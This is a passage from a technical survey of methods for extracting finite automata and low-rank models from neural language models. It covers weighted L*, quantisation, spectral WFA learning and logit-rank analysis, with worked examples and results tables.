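The first stage puts all three rows in one group, because a connects ε to aa. The probabilities span 0.16, or 1.6 times the tolerance, so the third stage divides the group into two. The middle of the range is exactly 0.58, so the row for a could go either way:

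- If a joins ε, the group {ε, a} leads to itself from ε but to {aa} from a. The fourth stage has to split it, and the PDFA has three states.
- If a joins aa, every transition is unambiguous, and the PDFA has two states. The second state continues with probability 0.61, the weighted average of 0.58 and 0.66.

Both PDFAs are correct to within the tolerance, so the equivalence query accepts either. Neither is the smallest, because the one-state PDFA with probability 0.58 is also within the tolerance. Weighted L* can't return it once ε and aa are both rows, because these two prefixes are not t-equal, even though 0.58 is within the tolerance of both their probabilities.

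Weiss and colleagues' worked example has the same problem. One column has the entries 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the prefixes aa, aaa and b. At t = 0.1, the algorithm groups aa with aaa and leaves b on its own.

### Rare strings and early stopping

An RNN usually gives a small probability even to tokens that never occurred in training, and training did not constrain its behavior after them. A learner that follows such tokens can create many useless states. Weighted L* therefore has a probability threshold for suffixes as well as one for the last symbol of a prefix. It adds a suffix as a column only if the suffix meets the threshold after both of the prefixes that it separates. With the usual threshold of 0.01, a suffix of three symbols with probability 0.2 each is too rare, because its probability is 0.008.

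The thresholds may not keep the table small, so Weiss and colleagues also limited it to 5,000 rows and 100 columns in most experiments on larger languages. When the table reaches the column limit, the algorithm stops checking consistency but continues to add rows. When the table reaches the row limit or time runs out, the algorithm builds a PDFA from the table as it stands. It processes the most probable prefixes first, so the missing rows tend to belong to rare prefixes.

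### What the guarantee covers

When the algorithm stops, each next-token probability of the PDFA is within t of the target's after every prefix that has its own row in the table. The table also contains all shorter beginnings of each such prefix, so reading the prefix leads, one symbol at a time, to the state whose group contains it. The probabilities in that state are averages over a clique. The values in each average are within t of each other, so the average is within t of each of them.

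The guarantee does not cover extensions that the algorithm queried but did not add as rows. With 60 symbols, there are 3,661 prefixes of up to two symbols and 216,000 of exactly three, so a table of 5,000 rows can't include every three-symbol prefix. A perfect equivalence query would extend the guarantee to all strings, but sampling gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't keep the probabilities of whole strings close in relative terms. If the target gives each symbol in a string probability 0.5 and the PDFA gives it 0.6, every step is within a tolerance of 0.1. For a string of 20 symbols, though, the PDFA's probability is about 38 times the target's.

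Weiss and colleagues also prove that, as long as the algorithm runs, it adds a new row after a finite number of operations, so the set of prefixes with a guarantee keeps growing. They do not prove that it finishes. Non-transitivity also weakens the bound on the number of columns. With true equality, the number of columns would grow at most linearly with the number of rows, but with tolerance each pair of rows may need its own column, because a suffix that separates two rows can leave both t-equal to a third. For 5,000 rows, that makes up to about 12.5 million columns, so the limit of 100 columns matters in practice.

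### Results on benchmark languages

Weiss and colleagues tested weighted L* on two-layer LSTMs and compared it with three other methods. The spectral method computes a WFA from a table of string probabilities. An n-gram model predicts each symbol from the previous n − 1 symbols, using counts from samples. ALERGIA builds a PDFA from samples by merging states that appear to have similar continuations.

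Ten of the networks came from SPiCe, a 2016 competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The table gives the word error rate, the share of positions at which the extracted model and the network have different most likely next symbols. Weiss and colleagues measured it on 2,000 strings sampled from each network.

| SPiCe language | Symbols | Weighted L* | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA | States, weighted L* |
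|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 35.3% | 4,988 |
| 1 | 20 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 37.6% | 152 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 41.9% | 962 |
| 3 | 10 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% | 67.9% | 675 |
| 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 63.9% | 4,999 |
| 6 | 60 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 68.7% | 5,000 |
| 7 | 20 | 62.6% | 80.1% | 44.1% | 73.5% | 4,996 |
| 9 | 11 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 50.1% | 4,992 |
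| 10 | 20 | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 81.0% | 4,987 |
| 14 | 27 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 64.1% | 4,999 |

Weighted L* was clearly the best method on languages 1 to 3, which are small and synthetic. On language 2, its error rate was less than a third of the next best method's. From language 4 onwards, where the data came from natural language, software and biology, n-grams did best on every language. On language 14, the error rate of weighted L* was more than five times that of n-grams.

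The English verbs mentioned earlier are language 4, and the n-grams had the same advantages on the languages after it: five million samples and a much larger table. Weiss and colleagues also tried every n from one to six and reported the best score. But the n-grams probably succeeded mainly because the next symbol in such data depends mostly on the last few symbols, which an n-gram model always uses. When a PDFA leaves the part of the target covered by its table, it moves to the best-fitting state and may discard some of the recent context.

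For all the results in the table, weighted L* stopped before it reached equivalence. It reached equivalence only in another run on language 1, with t = 0.1, when the equivalence query accepted a PDFA with a single state. That PDFA makes the same prediction after every prefix and was useless, with a word error rate of 37.6%. The sampled distributions were all within 0.1 of the PDFA's, but a difference that small can still change which of 20 symbols is the most likely. The table's result for language 1 comes from a run with t = 0.05 and no thresholds, so the improvement may not be due to the smaller tolerance alone. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the query accepts a PDFA too quickly.

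Seven other networks had learned probabilistic versions of the Tomita languages, in which the symbol 0 has probability 0.665 in accepting states and 0.285 in rejecting states. Weighted L* recovered the structure of all seven PDFAs, which have two to five states, in about a minute each. Error rates were below 1% on all seven for the spectral method and below 5% for ALERGIA, but reached 16% on two for n-grams.

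The last three targets require memory of the whole string, so no n-gram model can represent them. One PDFA cycles through nine states whatever the input, another cycles through five, and the third tracks whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. The table gives each model's word error rate, with its size in brackets. Size is the number of states for the two kinds of PDFA and the WFA, and the number of contexts for the n-gram model.

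| Target | Weighted L* | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state cycle | 0% (9) | 0% (80) | 12.9% (63) | 0.4% (56) |
| Five-state cycle | 0% (5) | 0.2% (49) | 12.0% (3,859) | 2.3% (25) |
| Odd and even counts | 0% (4) | 0% (44) | 18.9% (63) | 2.0% (47) |

Weighted L* again recovered the structure exactly, in 15 to 73 seconds. The spectral method was almost as accurate but needed many more states.

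Weighted L* narrowly succeeded on the third target. Three of the target's states give 0 a probability of 0.525, and the fourth gives it 0.425. Probabilities that differ by exactly 0.1 count as equal at t = 0.1, so the original PDFA would look like a single state. Weighted L* found four states because the network's probabilities differed by slightly more than 0.1.

### Fixed intervals instead of a tolerance

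Quantisation avoids the problem of non-transitivity. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as the same if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall into the same interval. Each distribution therefore belongs to exactly one class. Weiss and colleagues considered this rule in a footnote but worried that it would separate distributions too aggressively at the edges of the intervals. With κ = 10, for example, probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 fall into different intervals, while 0.501 and 0.599 fall into the same one.

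*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner based on quantisation. Each query returns a complete next-token distribution. The learner stores these answers in a classification tree like the one Kearns and Vazirani used for DFAs, except that each node has one branch for each class of distributions instead of two branches. The learner needs no clustering, because the branches already determine which prefixes belong together.

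Probabilities in the same interval differ by at most 1/κ, so if the equivalence query is reliable, the resulting PDFA is within a tolerance of 1/κ after every prefix. But probabilities much closer than 1/κ can still fall into different intervals.

On randomly generated PDFAs, Mayr and colleagues found their learner orders of magnitude faster than a table-based learner that uses clustering, as weighted L* does. The two learners differ in both their rule for matching distributions and their data structure, so the comparison does not show how much of the speedup comes from quantisation. The equivalence query also compared the states of the target and hypothesis automata directly, which is impossible when the target is a neural network.

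On the small target, increasing κ narrows the quantisation intervals but can reduce the number of states. With κ = 2, the only edge is at 0.5. It separates the start, where $ has probability 0.50, from all later prefixes, where $ has probability 0.42 or 0.34, so the PDFA has two states. With κ = 3, the edges are at 1/3 and 2/3, and all the probabilities lie between them, so the PDFA has one state. With κ = 10, it has three.

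### Other rules for sameness

Other rules can suit a particular use better. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, extended the tree learner to any equivalence relation between distributions and applied it to LSTMs and transformers, using Angluin's random tests for equivalence queries. One of their rules treats two distributions as the same if their symbols have the same order when sorted by probability. Another requires only that they have the same set of r most likely symbols. Some anomaly detectors flag a sequence if any symbol in it is not among the model's top r predictions. If a PDFA always has the same top r symbols as the network, it can replace the network in such a detector without changing which sequences are flagged, even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

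A coarser rule for distributions does not always give a smaller automaton. In an example with five states, quantisation with κ = 2 puts the five distributions into two classes, but the PDFA still needs all five states because states in the same class behave differently after some continuation. Comparing the order of the symbols by probability gives four classes and four states, and comparing only the most likely symbol gives three classes and three states.

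The coarsest option is to ignore probabilities and record only which symbols may come next. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, study learning from positive examples labelled with this information for every prefix. They note that efficient algorithms for this setting can learn a language model's truncated support, the set of strings that remain possible once unlikely tokens are excluded. The small target allows both a and $ after every prefix, so under this option it would have only one state.

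### What transitivity buys

*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) studies L* with a transitive rule, which sorts distributions into classes. Two prefixes are equivalent if the target's distributions after them fall into the same class, and still do when the same continuation is added to both, whatever that continuation is. This is the Myhill–Nerode construction with classes of distributions in place of labels, and most of the theory still holds. The number of equivalence classes is finite exactly when some PDFA matches the target under the rule. In that case, L* with a perfect equivalence query always stops and returns an automaton with the fewest possible states. Any distribution from the right class can serve as a state's prediction.

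With a tolerance, this connection no longer holds. Carrasco and colleagues construct a target for which a one-state PDFA is within the tolerance, although no finite grouping into cliques exists. The alphabet again has only the symbol a. The probability of another a is 0.4 after certain numbers of a's with growing gaps between them, such as 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and 0.6 after all other numbers. With t = 0.15, a PDFA that always gives 0.5 is within the tolerance everywhere.

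A learner that groups prefixes into cliques can't find this PDFA. For example, the prefixes with one a and three a's both have probability 0.4. Adding two a's to each gives three a's, with probability 0.4, and five a's, with probability 0.6. This difference exceeds the tolerance, so the two prefixes need separate states. Because the gaps keep growing, the same argument separates every pair of numbers on the list, and the learner needs infinitely many states.

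Quantisation gives finitely many classes in this case only if one accepts a larger error. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.15 takes at least seven intervals, which always separate 0.4 from 0.6, so there are again infinitely many classes. With κ = 3, both values fall into the middle interval and the learner returns one state, but the error is only guaranteed to be at most 1/3. The advantage of quantisation is that κ determines the number of states for a given target, whereas under a tolerance the number can depend on how the algorithm forms the groups, as it did for the small target.

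### Exact learning from whole-string weights

L* can also use the probabilities of whole strings if it treats two rows as the same when one is a constant multiple of the other, as Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues do in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024). Two prefixes that lead to the same state give every continuation the same conditional probability, so the probabilities of the whole strings differ only by a constant factor, the ratio of the two prefixes' probabilities.

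For the small target, two columns are enough.

| Prefix | Column ε | Column a | Second entry divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5000 | 0.2100 | 0.42 |
| a | 0.2100 | 0.0986 | 0.47 |
| aa | 0.0986 | 0.0651 | 0.66 |
| aaa | 0.0651 | 0.0430 | 0.66 |

The row for aaa is 0.66 times the row for aa, so the two prefixes share a state. No other two rows are proportional, so there are three states. The learner finds the exact automaton from the probabilities of five strings, without a counterexample.

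Pasti and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a minimal automaton if the target is a deterministic weighted automaton. The algorithm also works for weights other than probabilities if they can be divided. Methods that solve linear equations also need subtraction, which some systems of weights lack. The running time grows as N⁵M²|Σ|², where N is the number of states, M the length of the longest counterexample and |Σ| the size of the alphabet. Doubling the number of states can therefore make the algorithm 32 times slower.

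Exact comparison is a drawback for neural networks. If the ratio is 0.6600 after one prefix and 0.6601 after another, the algorithm creates two states, so it has the same problem as plain L*. Pasti and colleagues acknowledge that not every language model has an efficient finite-state representation and that in practice one may have to learn a simplified version. They report no experiments.

### A tolerance on whole-string probabilities

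Baumgartner and Verwer designed a learner for targets that reveal only whole-string probabilities, and it allows for errors. It estimates next-symbol probabilities from the strings it has queried, then merges two prefixes if doing so changes no queried string's probability by more than a fixed amount μ.

This rule allows larger errors in next-token probabilities after rare prefixes than after common ones. If a merged state has the wrong probability of ending after the prefix w, the error in the probability of the complete string w is the error in that ending probability times the probability of reaching w. On the small target, merging a with ε changes the ending probability after a from 0.42 to 0.50. The target reaches a with probability 0.5, so the probability of the string a changes by 0.04.

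With μ = 0.05, the learner therefore returns one state that continues with probability 0.50. No string's probability is off by more than 0.04, but the next-token probability is off by 0.16 after every prefix of two or more a's. These errors compound, so a string of ten a's is about seven times as likely under the target as under the PDFA. A smaller μ pushes the problem to less likely prefixes but doesn't remove it, because the rule can't detect any error after a prefix whose probability is below μ. Weighted L* avoids this problem by using conditional probabilities.

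Estimation errors can also produce probabilities above 1. Suppose a prefix has a true probability of 0.4 and the string ends there 90% of the time, so the complete string has probability 0.36. A learner that estimates the prefix's probability as 0.3 has to set the ending probability to 1.2 to match. Baumgartner and Verwer suggest querying more strings until the estimates become valid, or capping the ending probability just below 1. With the cap, the PDFA no longer reproduces the queried probabilities exactly.

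For the ten TAYSIR networks, Baumgartner and Verwer set μ to 0.0001, and extraction took between 3 and 106 minutes on a laptop. They describe the mean squared errors as very low. The largest was 0.000021, which has a square root of about 0.0046, or 46 times μ. On eight of the ten networks, the root mean squared error was above μ, so the PDFA's error exceeded the intended bound on at least some test strings. The bound applies only to strings the learner has queried, and the equivalence query tested 10,000 random strings. With dozens of symbols, most random strings probably have negligible probability under both models, which makes them weak tests.

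### The methods on the same target

The next table compares the methods on the small target. The last column describes what would happen if the network's probabilities varied irregularly by up to 0.001 from one prefix to the next.

| Method | States | Largest error in a next-token probability | Effect of irregular variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L*, t = 0.1 | 2 or 3 | 0.05 or 0 | none to speak of |
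| Quantisation, κ = 3 | 1 | 0.16 | none to speak of |
| Quantisation, κ = 4 | 2 | 0.08 | may leave one state, with an error of about 0.16 |
| Quantisation, κ = 10 | 3 | 0 | none to speak of |
| Quantisation, κ = 50 | 3 | 0 | may never stop |
| Exact weighted L* | 3 | 0 | never stops |
| Whole-string probabilities, μ = 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 | none to speak of |

Quantisation with κ = 4 has an edge at 0.5, where both probabilities at the start lie. If the network gives 0.5005 to a and 0.4995 to $, the start falls into the same class as all later prefixes, and the PDFA has only one state. With κ = 50, there is also an edge at 0.66, so the probabilities after long prefixes fall sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, and the learner treats the difference as real. Someone who knows the target can choose a κ that avoids both problems. With an unknown network that has many states and thousands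 of tokens, some probabilities will almost certainly lie near an edge. Weighted L* handles such variation better because its tolerance has no fixed edges, but as a result two correct runs can return PDFAs of different sizes.

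## Automata whose state is a vector: spectral and low-rank extraction

A PDFA is in exactly one state at a time, so it needs a separate state for every distinct way its target can behave after a prefix. A WFA keeps a vector of numbers instead, which lets it exactly represent some language models that have infinitely many behavioural states. A learner finds a WFA using linear algebra, without having to decide which prefixes count as the same state.

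### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function f has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the entry f(uv) where they meet, which is the target's value on the joined string. The observation table of L* is a finite piece of such a matrix, with labels as entries. In the example below, f gives the probability of a whole string.

Suppose a language model over the single symbol a begins by choosing one of two hidden sources with equal probability. At each step, the first source adds another a with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. A string of n a's then has probability 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.2ⁿ.

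| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a | Suffix aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| a | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.0544 |
| aa | 0.08 | 0.0544 | 0.0416 |

A long string probably comes from the first source, so the probability of another a rises from 0.5 to 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. No PDFA can match this exactly. Yet every row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the first two. For instance, the row for aa is the row for a minus 0.16 times the row for ε. The matrix's rank, the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others, is therefore 2.

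Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974 proved that some WFA computes f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and that the smallest such WFA has as many states as the rank. Finite rank is necessary because, in a WFA with n states, the value of uv is the product of a row vector of length n, which depends only on u, and a column vector of length n, which depends only on v. A matrix of such products has rank at most n.

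By this theorem, the number of states needed is the number of linearly independent rows, rather than the number of distinct rows as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, so two states are enough here even though no two rows are equal.

### Reading a WFA off a finite block

The other half of the proof is a recipe for building the WFA:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, each including ε. Query the target on every combination and put the answers in a block H.
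2. For each symbol σ, fill a second block H(σ) with the values of uσv, so that σ stands between the prefix and the suffix.
3. Write H as a product FG, where F has r columns, G has r rows, and r is the rank of H.
4. Multiply the ε row of H by G⁺ to get the initial vector α, and F⁺ by the ε column of H to get the final vector β. The matrix for σ is F⁺H(σ)G⁺. The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse if the matrix has one.

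In the example, the prefixes ε and a and the suffixes ε and a are enough. H has the rows (0.5, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.08), and H(a) has the rows (0.16, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.0544). The simplest factorisation sets F to the identity matrix and G to H. The recipe then gives α = (1, 0) and β = (0.5, 0.16), and the matrix for a has the rows (0, 1) and (−0.16, 1).

With this factorisation, the current prefix's row is a weighted sum of the rows for ε and a, and the state's two numbers are the weights. After aa the state is (−0.16, 1), as found above. After aaa it is (−0.16, 0.84), so the value of aaa is −0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.0544, which is correct. The WFA is correct for strings of every length, although the learner queried only ε, a, aa and aaa.

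This works because the block has the same rank as the whole matrix. If its rank were lower, the recipe would return a wrong WFA, with no equivalence query to reveal the error. For the classifier that accepts a single 40-bit string, the full matrix has rank 41. If no prefix and suffix in the block join to form that string, H contains only zeros, and the resulting WFA assigns 0 to every string.

With a neural network, small irregularities usually make the rank of H as large as the block allows. The spectral method therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which writes H as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by their sizes, called singular values. The learner keeps the r largest matrices and discards the rest, so the user sets the number of states directly by choosing r.

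### Results on recurrent networks

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian tested this method in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*. They trained RNNs on strings from 48 artificial sources, which had 4 to 23 symbols and 6 to 73 states, and on two real data sets. They took prefixes and suffixes from randomly generated strings. They tried ranks from 1 to 100, with up to 1,400 prefixes and 1,400 suffixes.

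One of their measures compares how well the network and the WFA predict the artificial source. The ratio of their perplexities is 1 if they do equally well and lower if the WFA does worse. Of the 47 sources with published figures, 43 had a ratio of at least 0.97. Another measure compares the WFA's five most likely next symbols with the network's, with a perfect score of 1. This score was at least 0.9 for 28 sources but below 0.8 for 12.

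| Source | Perplexity ratio | Test strings with a negative value | Next-symbol score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 5% | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 25% | 0.79 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 41% | 0.57 |
| 21 | 1.05 | 37% | 0.54 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the best setting for each measure separately. Sources 34 and 21 also show that a near-perfect perplexity ratio can coexist with poor next-symbol predictions. Perplexity weights each test string by its probability, so errors on improbable strings hardly affect it.

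Because a negative value cannot be a probability, the researchers treated such values as practically zero and replaced them with 10⁻³⁰ when computing perplexity. On sensor data on truck fuel consumption, more than 40% of the strings had negative values at high ranks, yet the perplexity stayed close to the best possible. They conclude that the network must assign these strings extremely low probabilities. But 14 of the 47 WFAs gave negative values to over a fifth of the test strings, which would be a serious fault in a program meant to flag impossible inputs.

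The recipe does not guarantee that the values form a probability distribution. If the target in the example gave aaa a probability of 0.062 instead of 0.0544, the recipe would return a WFA whose values eventually rise with every additional a, so their sum would be infinite.

The states are also hard to interpret. The example has a natural WFA with one state per source: α = (0.5, 0.5), β = (0.2, 0.8), and a matrix for a that multiplies the first entry by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. The recipe found a different WFA, with a transition of weight −0.16, that gives the same value to every string. Any invertible change of coordinates produces another equivalent WFA, and the singular value decomposition picks one by a criterion unrelated to what the states mean. Each symbol can also have a transition from every state to every state, so a WFA with 25 states and ten symbols may have 6,250 transition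 weights.

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing a low rank when readability matters. For source 24, a WFA with five states scored above 0.998 on both measures, but their drawing of it still leaves out transitions with weights below 0.05.

*Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021) extended the experiments to 62 data sets and again found that the WFAs approximated the networks well. It put more emphasis on speed, since a WFA runs faster than the network it approximates. A WFA is itself a simple kind of RNN. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2019) proved that on discrete symbols WFAs can compute exactly the same functions as second-order RNNs with linear activations, in which the update multiplies entries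 of the state by entries of the input. Spectral extraction therefore replaces a nonlinear recurrent network with a linear one.

Like Weiss and colleagues, Eyraud and Ayache say that their method suits any architecture, and they too tested it only on RNNs.

### From a one-layer transformer to a WFA

Agarwal and colleagues propose extracting a WFA from a transformer by first turning the transformer into an RNN and then applying the spectral method to the RNN. The transformer is a decoder with a single attention layer and no position encoding. The last token of the string supplies a query vector q, and each token i supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer outputs an average of the values, with each vᵢ weighted in proportion to exp(q·kᵢ).

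Their RNN reads the key-value pairs one at a time. Its state is the logarithm of the total weight so far and the weighted average of the values so far. When a new pair arrives, the RNN computes the pair's weight, adds it to the total and shifts the average towards the new value.

But all these weights depend on q, which belongs to the last token, so the RNN would need access to the last token when it reads the first. Agarwal and colleagues define an RNN as computing its next state only from its previous state and the current symbol, so their construction is not an RNN by their own definition.

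A state accumulated under one query can't generally be used to compute the average for another, as an example with single-number keys and values shows. One prefix has a token with key 1 and value 1, and a token with key 0 and value 0. A second prefix has a token with key 0 and value 1, and a token with key 1 and value 0. For the query 0, all weights are 1, so both prefixes have the same state, with a total weight of 2 and an average of 1/2. For the query ln 2, a key of 1 doubles the weight, so the average is 2/3 for the first prefix and 1/3 for the second, a difference that can't be recovered from their identical states.

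The construction shows that one can compute a single attention output in one pass over the keys and values once the query is known. It does not compress a prefix into a state from which the model can continue, which extraction would need. The output function in the published formulas also wrongly divides by the total weight, although the state already holds an average. For the query 0 in the example, this gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Removing the division corrects the error.

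A genuine RNN exists for this one-layer transformer. It only has to store the token counts, which are enough to summarise the history, and the last token, which supplies the query. This construction fails for deeper transformers, because in the second layer a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it.

The second step doesn't depend on the first. It fills Hankel blocks with the RNN's outputs, which are supposed to equal the transformer's, so a learner can query the transformer directly instead. Only the first step uses the transformer's weights, to compute the queries, keys and values. The second step's guarantee applies to any function on strings. If a matrix of rank r approximates the block with an error of η, the WFA's error on strings up to a chosen length θ is at most η times a factor that depends on θ, r and the size of the alphabet.

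Neither step shows that the rank is small. The one-layer transformer described earlier, which attends equally to all positions and outputs the share of 1s in the string, illustrates the problem.

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 0 | Suffix 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

This block is the top-left corner of the Hilbert matrix, in which no row is a weighted sum of the others, however large the block. The transformer's Hankel matrix therefore has infinite rank, so no WFA computes the function exactly. But the best rank-2 approximation of this block is off by less than 0.003 in every entry, so a small WFA may still come close on short strings.

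The main obstacle in practice is the amount of computation required. Agarwal and colleagues use all strings up to length θ as both prefixes and suffixes, so the block has about 4.2 million entries for two symbols and θ = 10, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 50,000 tokens and θ = 2. They have not implemented the reduction for real transformers. Sampling the prefixes and suffixes, as Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian did, makes the block small enough to compute but loses the guarantee.

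### Learning low-rank distributions from samples

An algorithm can avoid the exponentially large block if the target's rank is low. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, consider distributions over strings of a fixed length T. For each t below T, they form a matrix with a row for each prefix of length t and a column for each possible completion. Each entry is the probability of the completion given the prefix. The distribution has rank S if none of these matrices has rank above S. Conditioning divides each row of the Hankel matrix by the probability of its prefix, which leaves the rank unchanged. Any hidden Markov model with S hidden states has rank at most S.

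Liu and Moitra's learner submits a prefix and receives one randomly sampled completion, without probabilities. This is similar to the access a chatbot offers if the user can write the beginning of the reply. They prove that, for any target of rank S, the learner can find a distribution within η of the target with probability at least 1 − η, using a number of queries polynomial in S, T, the alphabet size and 1/η. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. An earlier algorithm by Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang worked only for targets with an additional property called high fidelity.

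For each length, the learner stores a small set of basis prefixes and the probability of each next symbol after each prefix. For every one-symbol extension of a basis prefix, it also stores the weights that express the extension's row as a combination of the rows of the basis prefixes for the next length. To generate text, it tracks the weights for the text so far, as the WFA with rows for ε and a did above.

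Errors are harder to control than in that exact example. With conditional probabilities, the row for aa is 1.47 times the row for a minus 0.47 times the row for ε, so errors in the two stored rows can nearly double. If this happens at every symbol, the error grows exponentially with the length of the string. To limit this growth, Liu and Moitra choose basis prefixes for which weights between −1 and 1 are enough, up to a small error. After each new symbol, their sampler also replaces its current estimate with the closest permitted distribution, which it finds by solving an optimisation problem. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for which this kind of correction keeps errors from compounding.

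### Why probabilities have high rank and logits do not

Real language models do not satisfy the assumption. Golowich and colleagues observe in their December 2025 paper that the likely continuations of one sampled history (the beginning of a text) are practically impossible after the others. The rows of the probability matrix have almost no large entries in the same columns, so no row is a weighted sum of the rest.

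The logit matrix can have a much lower rank than the probability matrix. Suppose a model reads 20 random bits and then repeats them, getting each bit right with probability 0.99. Each of the 2²⁰ histories favours a different continuation, and the probability matrix has rank 2²⁰, or about a million. A PDFA would also need at least a million states. But the two logits for the next bit are always 2.3 and −2.3 once their mean is subtracted, and the history determines only which bit gets which value. Every entry in a history's row is therefore a multiple of one of 20 signs, one for each bit in the history, so the logit matrix has rank 20.

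In October 2025, Golowich and colleagues measured logit matrices for five trained models: OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, Llama and Gemma models with about one billion each, and Mamba, a recurrent model with 1.4 billion. For the main experiments, they cut Wikipedia passages in two to get the histories and futures. Even after the reduction to 50 tokens per future described earlier, each matrix had about five billion entries. They approximated the matrices with ranks from 5 to 500.

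The singular values fell roughly as a power of their position in the ordering. If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, but below 0.5 the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. The exponent was 0.536 for the larger OLMo, slightly above 0.5 for most of the other matrices, and 0.374 for the smaller OLMo before any training.

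An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. Under Golowich and colleagues' bound, the relative error falls in inverse proportion to the rank raised to the power 0.036, so halving the error could take a rank over 200 million times higher. They also report that the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the matrix grows, which makes it risky to extrapolate from 10,000 histories to all possible ones.

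They also found that the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the low-rank approximation fell steadily as the rank increased, at nearly the same rate for the full matrix and for submatrices with as few as one-sixteenth of the entries. The power of 0.1 mentioned earlier comes from the December paper, which measured the average error in a logit for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only a little over a third.

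The design of the last layer does not explain the pattern. That layer computes all the logits from one vector, which limits the rank of a matrix of single next-token predictions. The design does not usefully limit the rank once the columns include longer futures, because each added token can change the vector in an unrelated way.

A generation experiment provides the best evidence that the low-rank structure carries real information. For each of 50 target passages, Golowich and colleagues found weights that approximately express its row as a sum of the rows for 40,000 other passages. They then appended each new token only to these other passages, combined the resulting logits using the same weights, and sampled the next token. Over 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to the smaller OLMo's than were those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the model itself when it could see only the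 last five tokens. This was true even when the 40,000 passages were nonsense made by shuffling tokens. Finding the weights still required queries about the target passage.

### Learning a model from its logits

A model with exact logit rank d is equivalent to an input-switched affine network (ISAN), an architecture that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 as an interpretable kind of RNN. Its state is a vector x with d entries. The network multiplies x by a matrix B to get logits, which it turns into probabilities for the next token. It then updates x by multiplying it by the matrix for the chosen token. Golowich and colleagues need a version in which the matrices may also depend on the position in the text. In the copying task, for instance, x would store the 20 signs, and B would read out a different one at each step.

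| Model | What it keeps after a prefix | How it predicts the next token |
|---|---|---|
| PDFA | one of finitely many states | looks up the state's distribution |
| WFA | a vector | divides one weighted sum of the entries by another |
| ISAN | a vector | computes logits as weighted sums of the entries |

An ISAN updates its state as a WFA does, but its predictions are always valid probabilities. This avoids the spectral method's problem with negative values.

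The polynomial-time learner in the December 2025 paper also works when the logit rank is only approximately low. Like L*, it proposes a model and repairs it when it finds a disagreement with the target. It keeps a set of test futures for each position and chooses basis histories whose rows, restricted to those futures, can represent the other rows. It checks the proposed model on text sampled from the target. If the predicted logits are wrong after some future, it adds that future to the set and starts again, much as L* adds a separating suffix as a new column. The process ends because only about d futures per position can add new information in a d-dimensional space.

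The algorithm's queries are also more natural than those of L*. Each query joins pieces of two texts sampled from the target, with one arbitrary token after each piece, so the low-rank approximation only has to hold on average over such strings, not on every string. Even so, the approximation error for OLMo 2 falls too slowly with rank for the theorem to cover that model.

Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a language model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, one of the learned model's stories introduced a baby bear and continued: "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Golowich and colleagues describe the stories as readable but report no measure of how closely the learned model matches its target.

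The algorithm returns tables of logits for the basis histories and a procedure for sampling. This output is not a finite automaton and need not be an ISAN. To generate each token, the procedure solves a linear program that finds bounded weights for all earlier positions at once, because computing them one step at a time would let errors grow exponentially. It therefore has to keep the entire text so far, as a transformer does.

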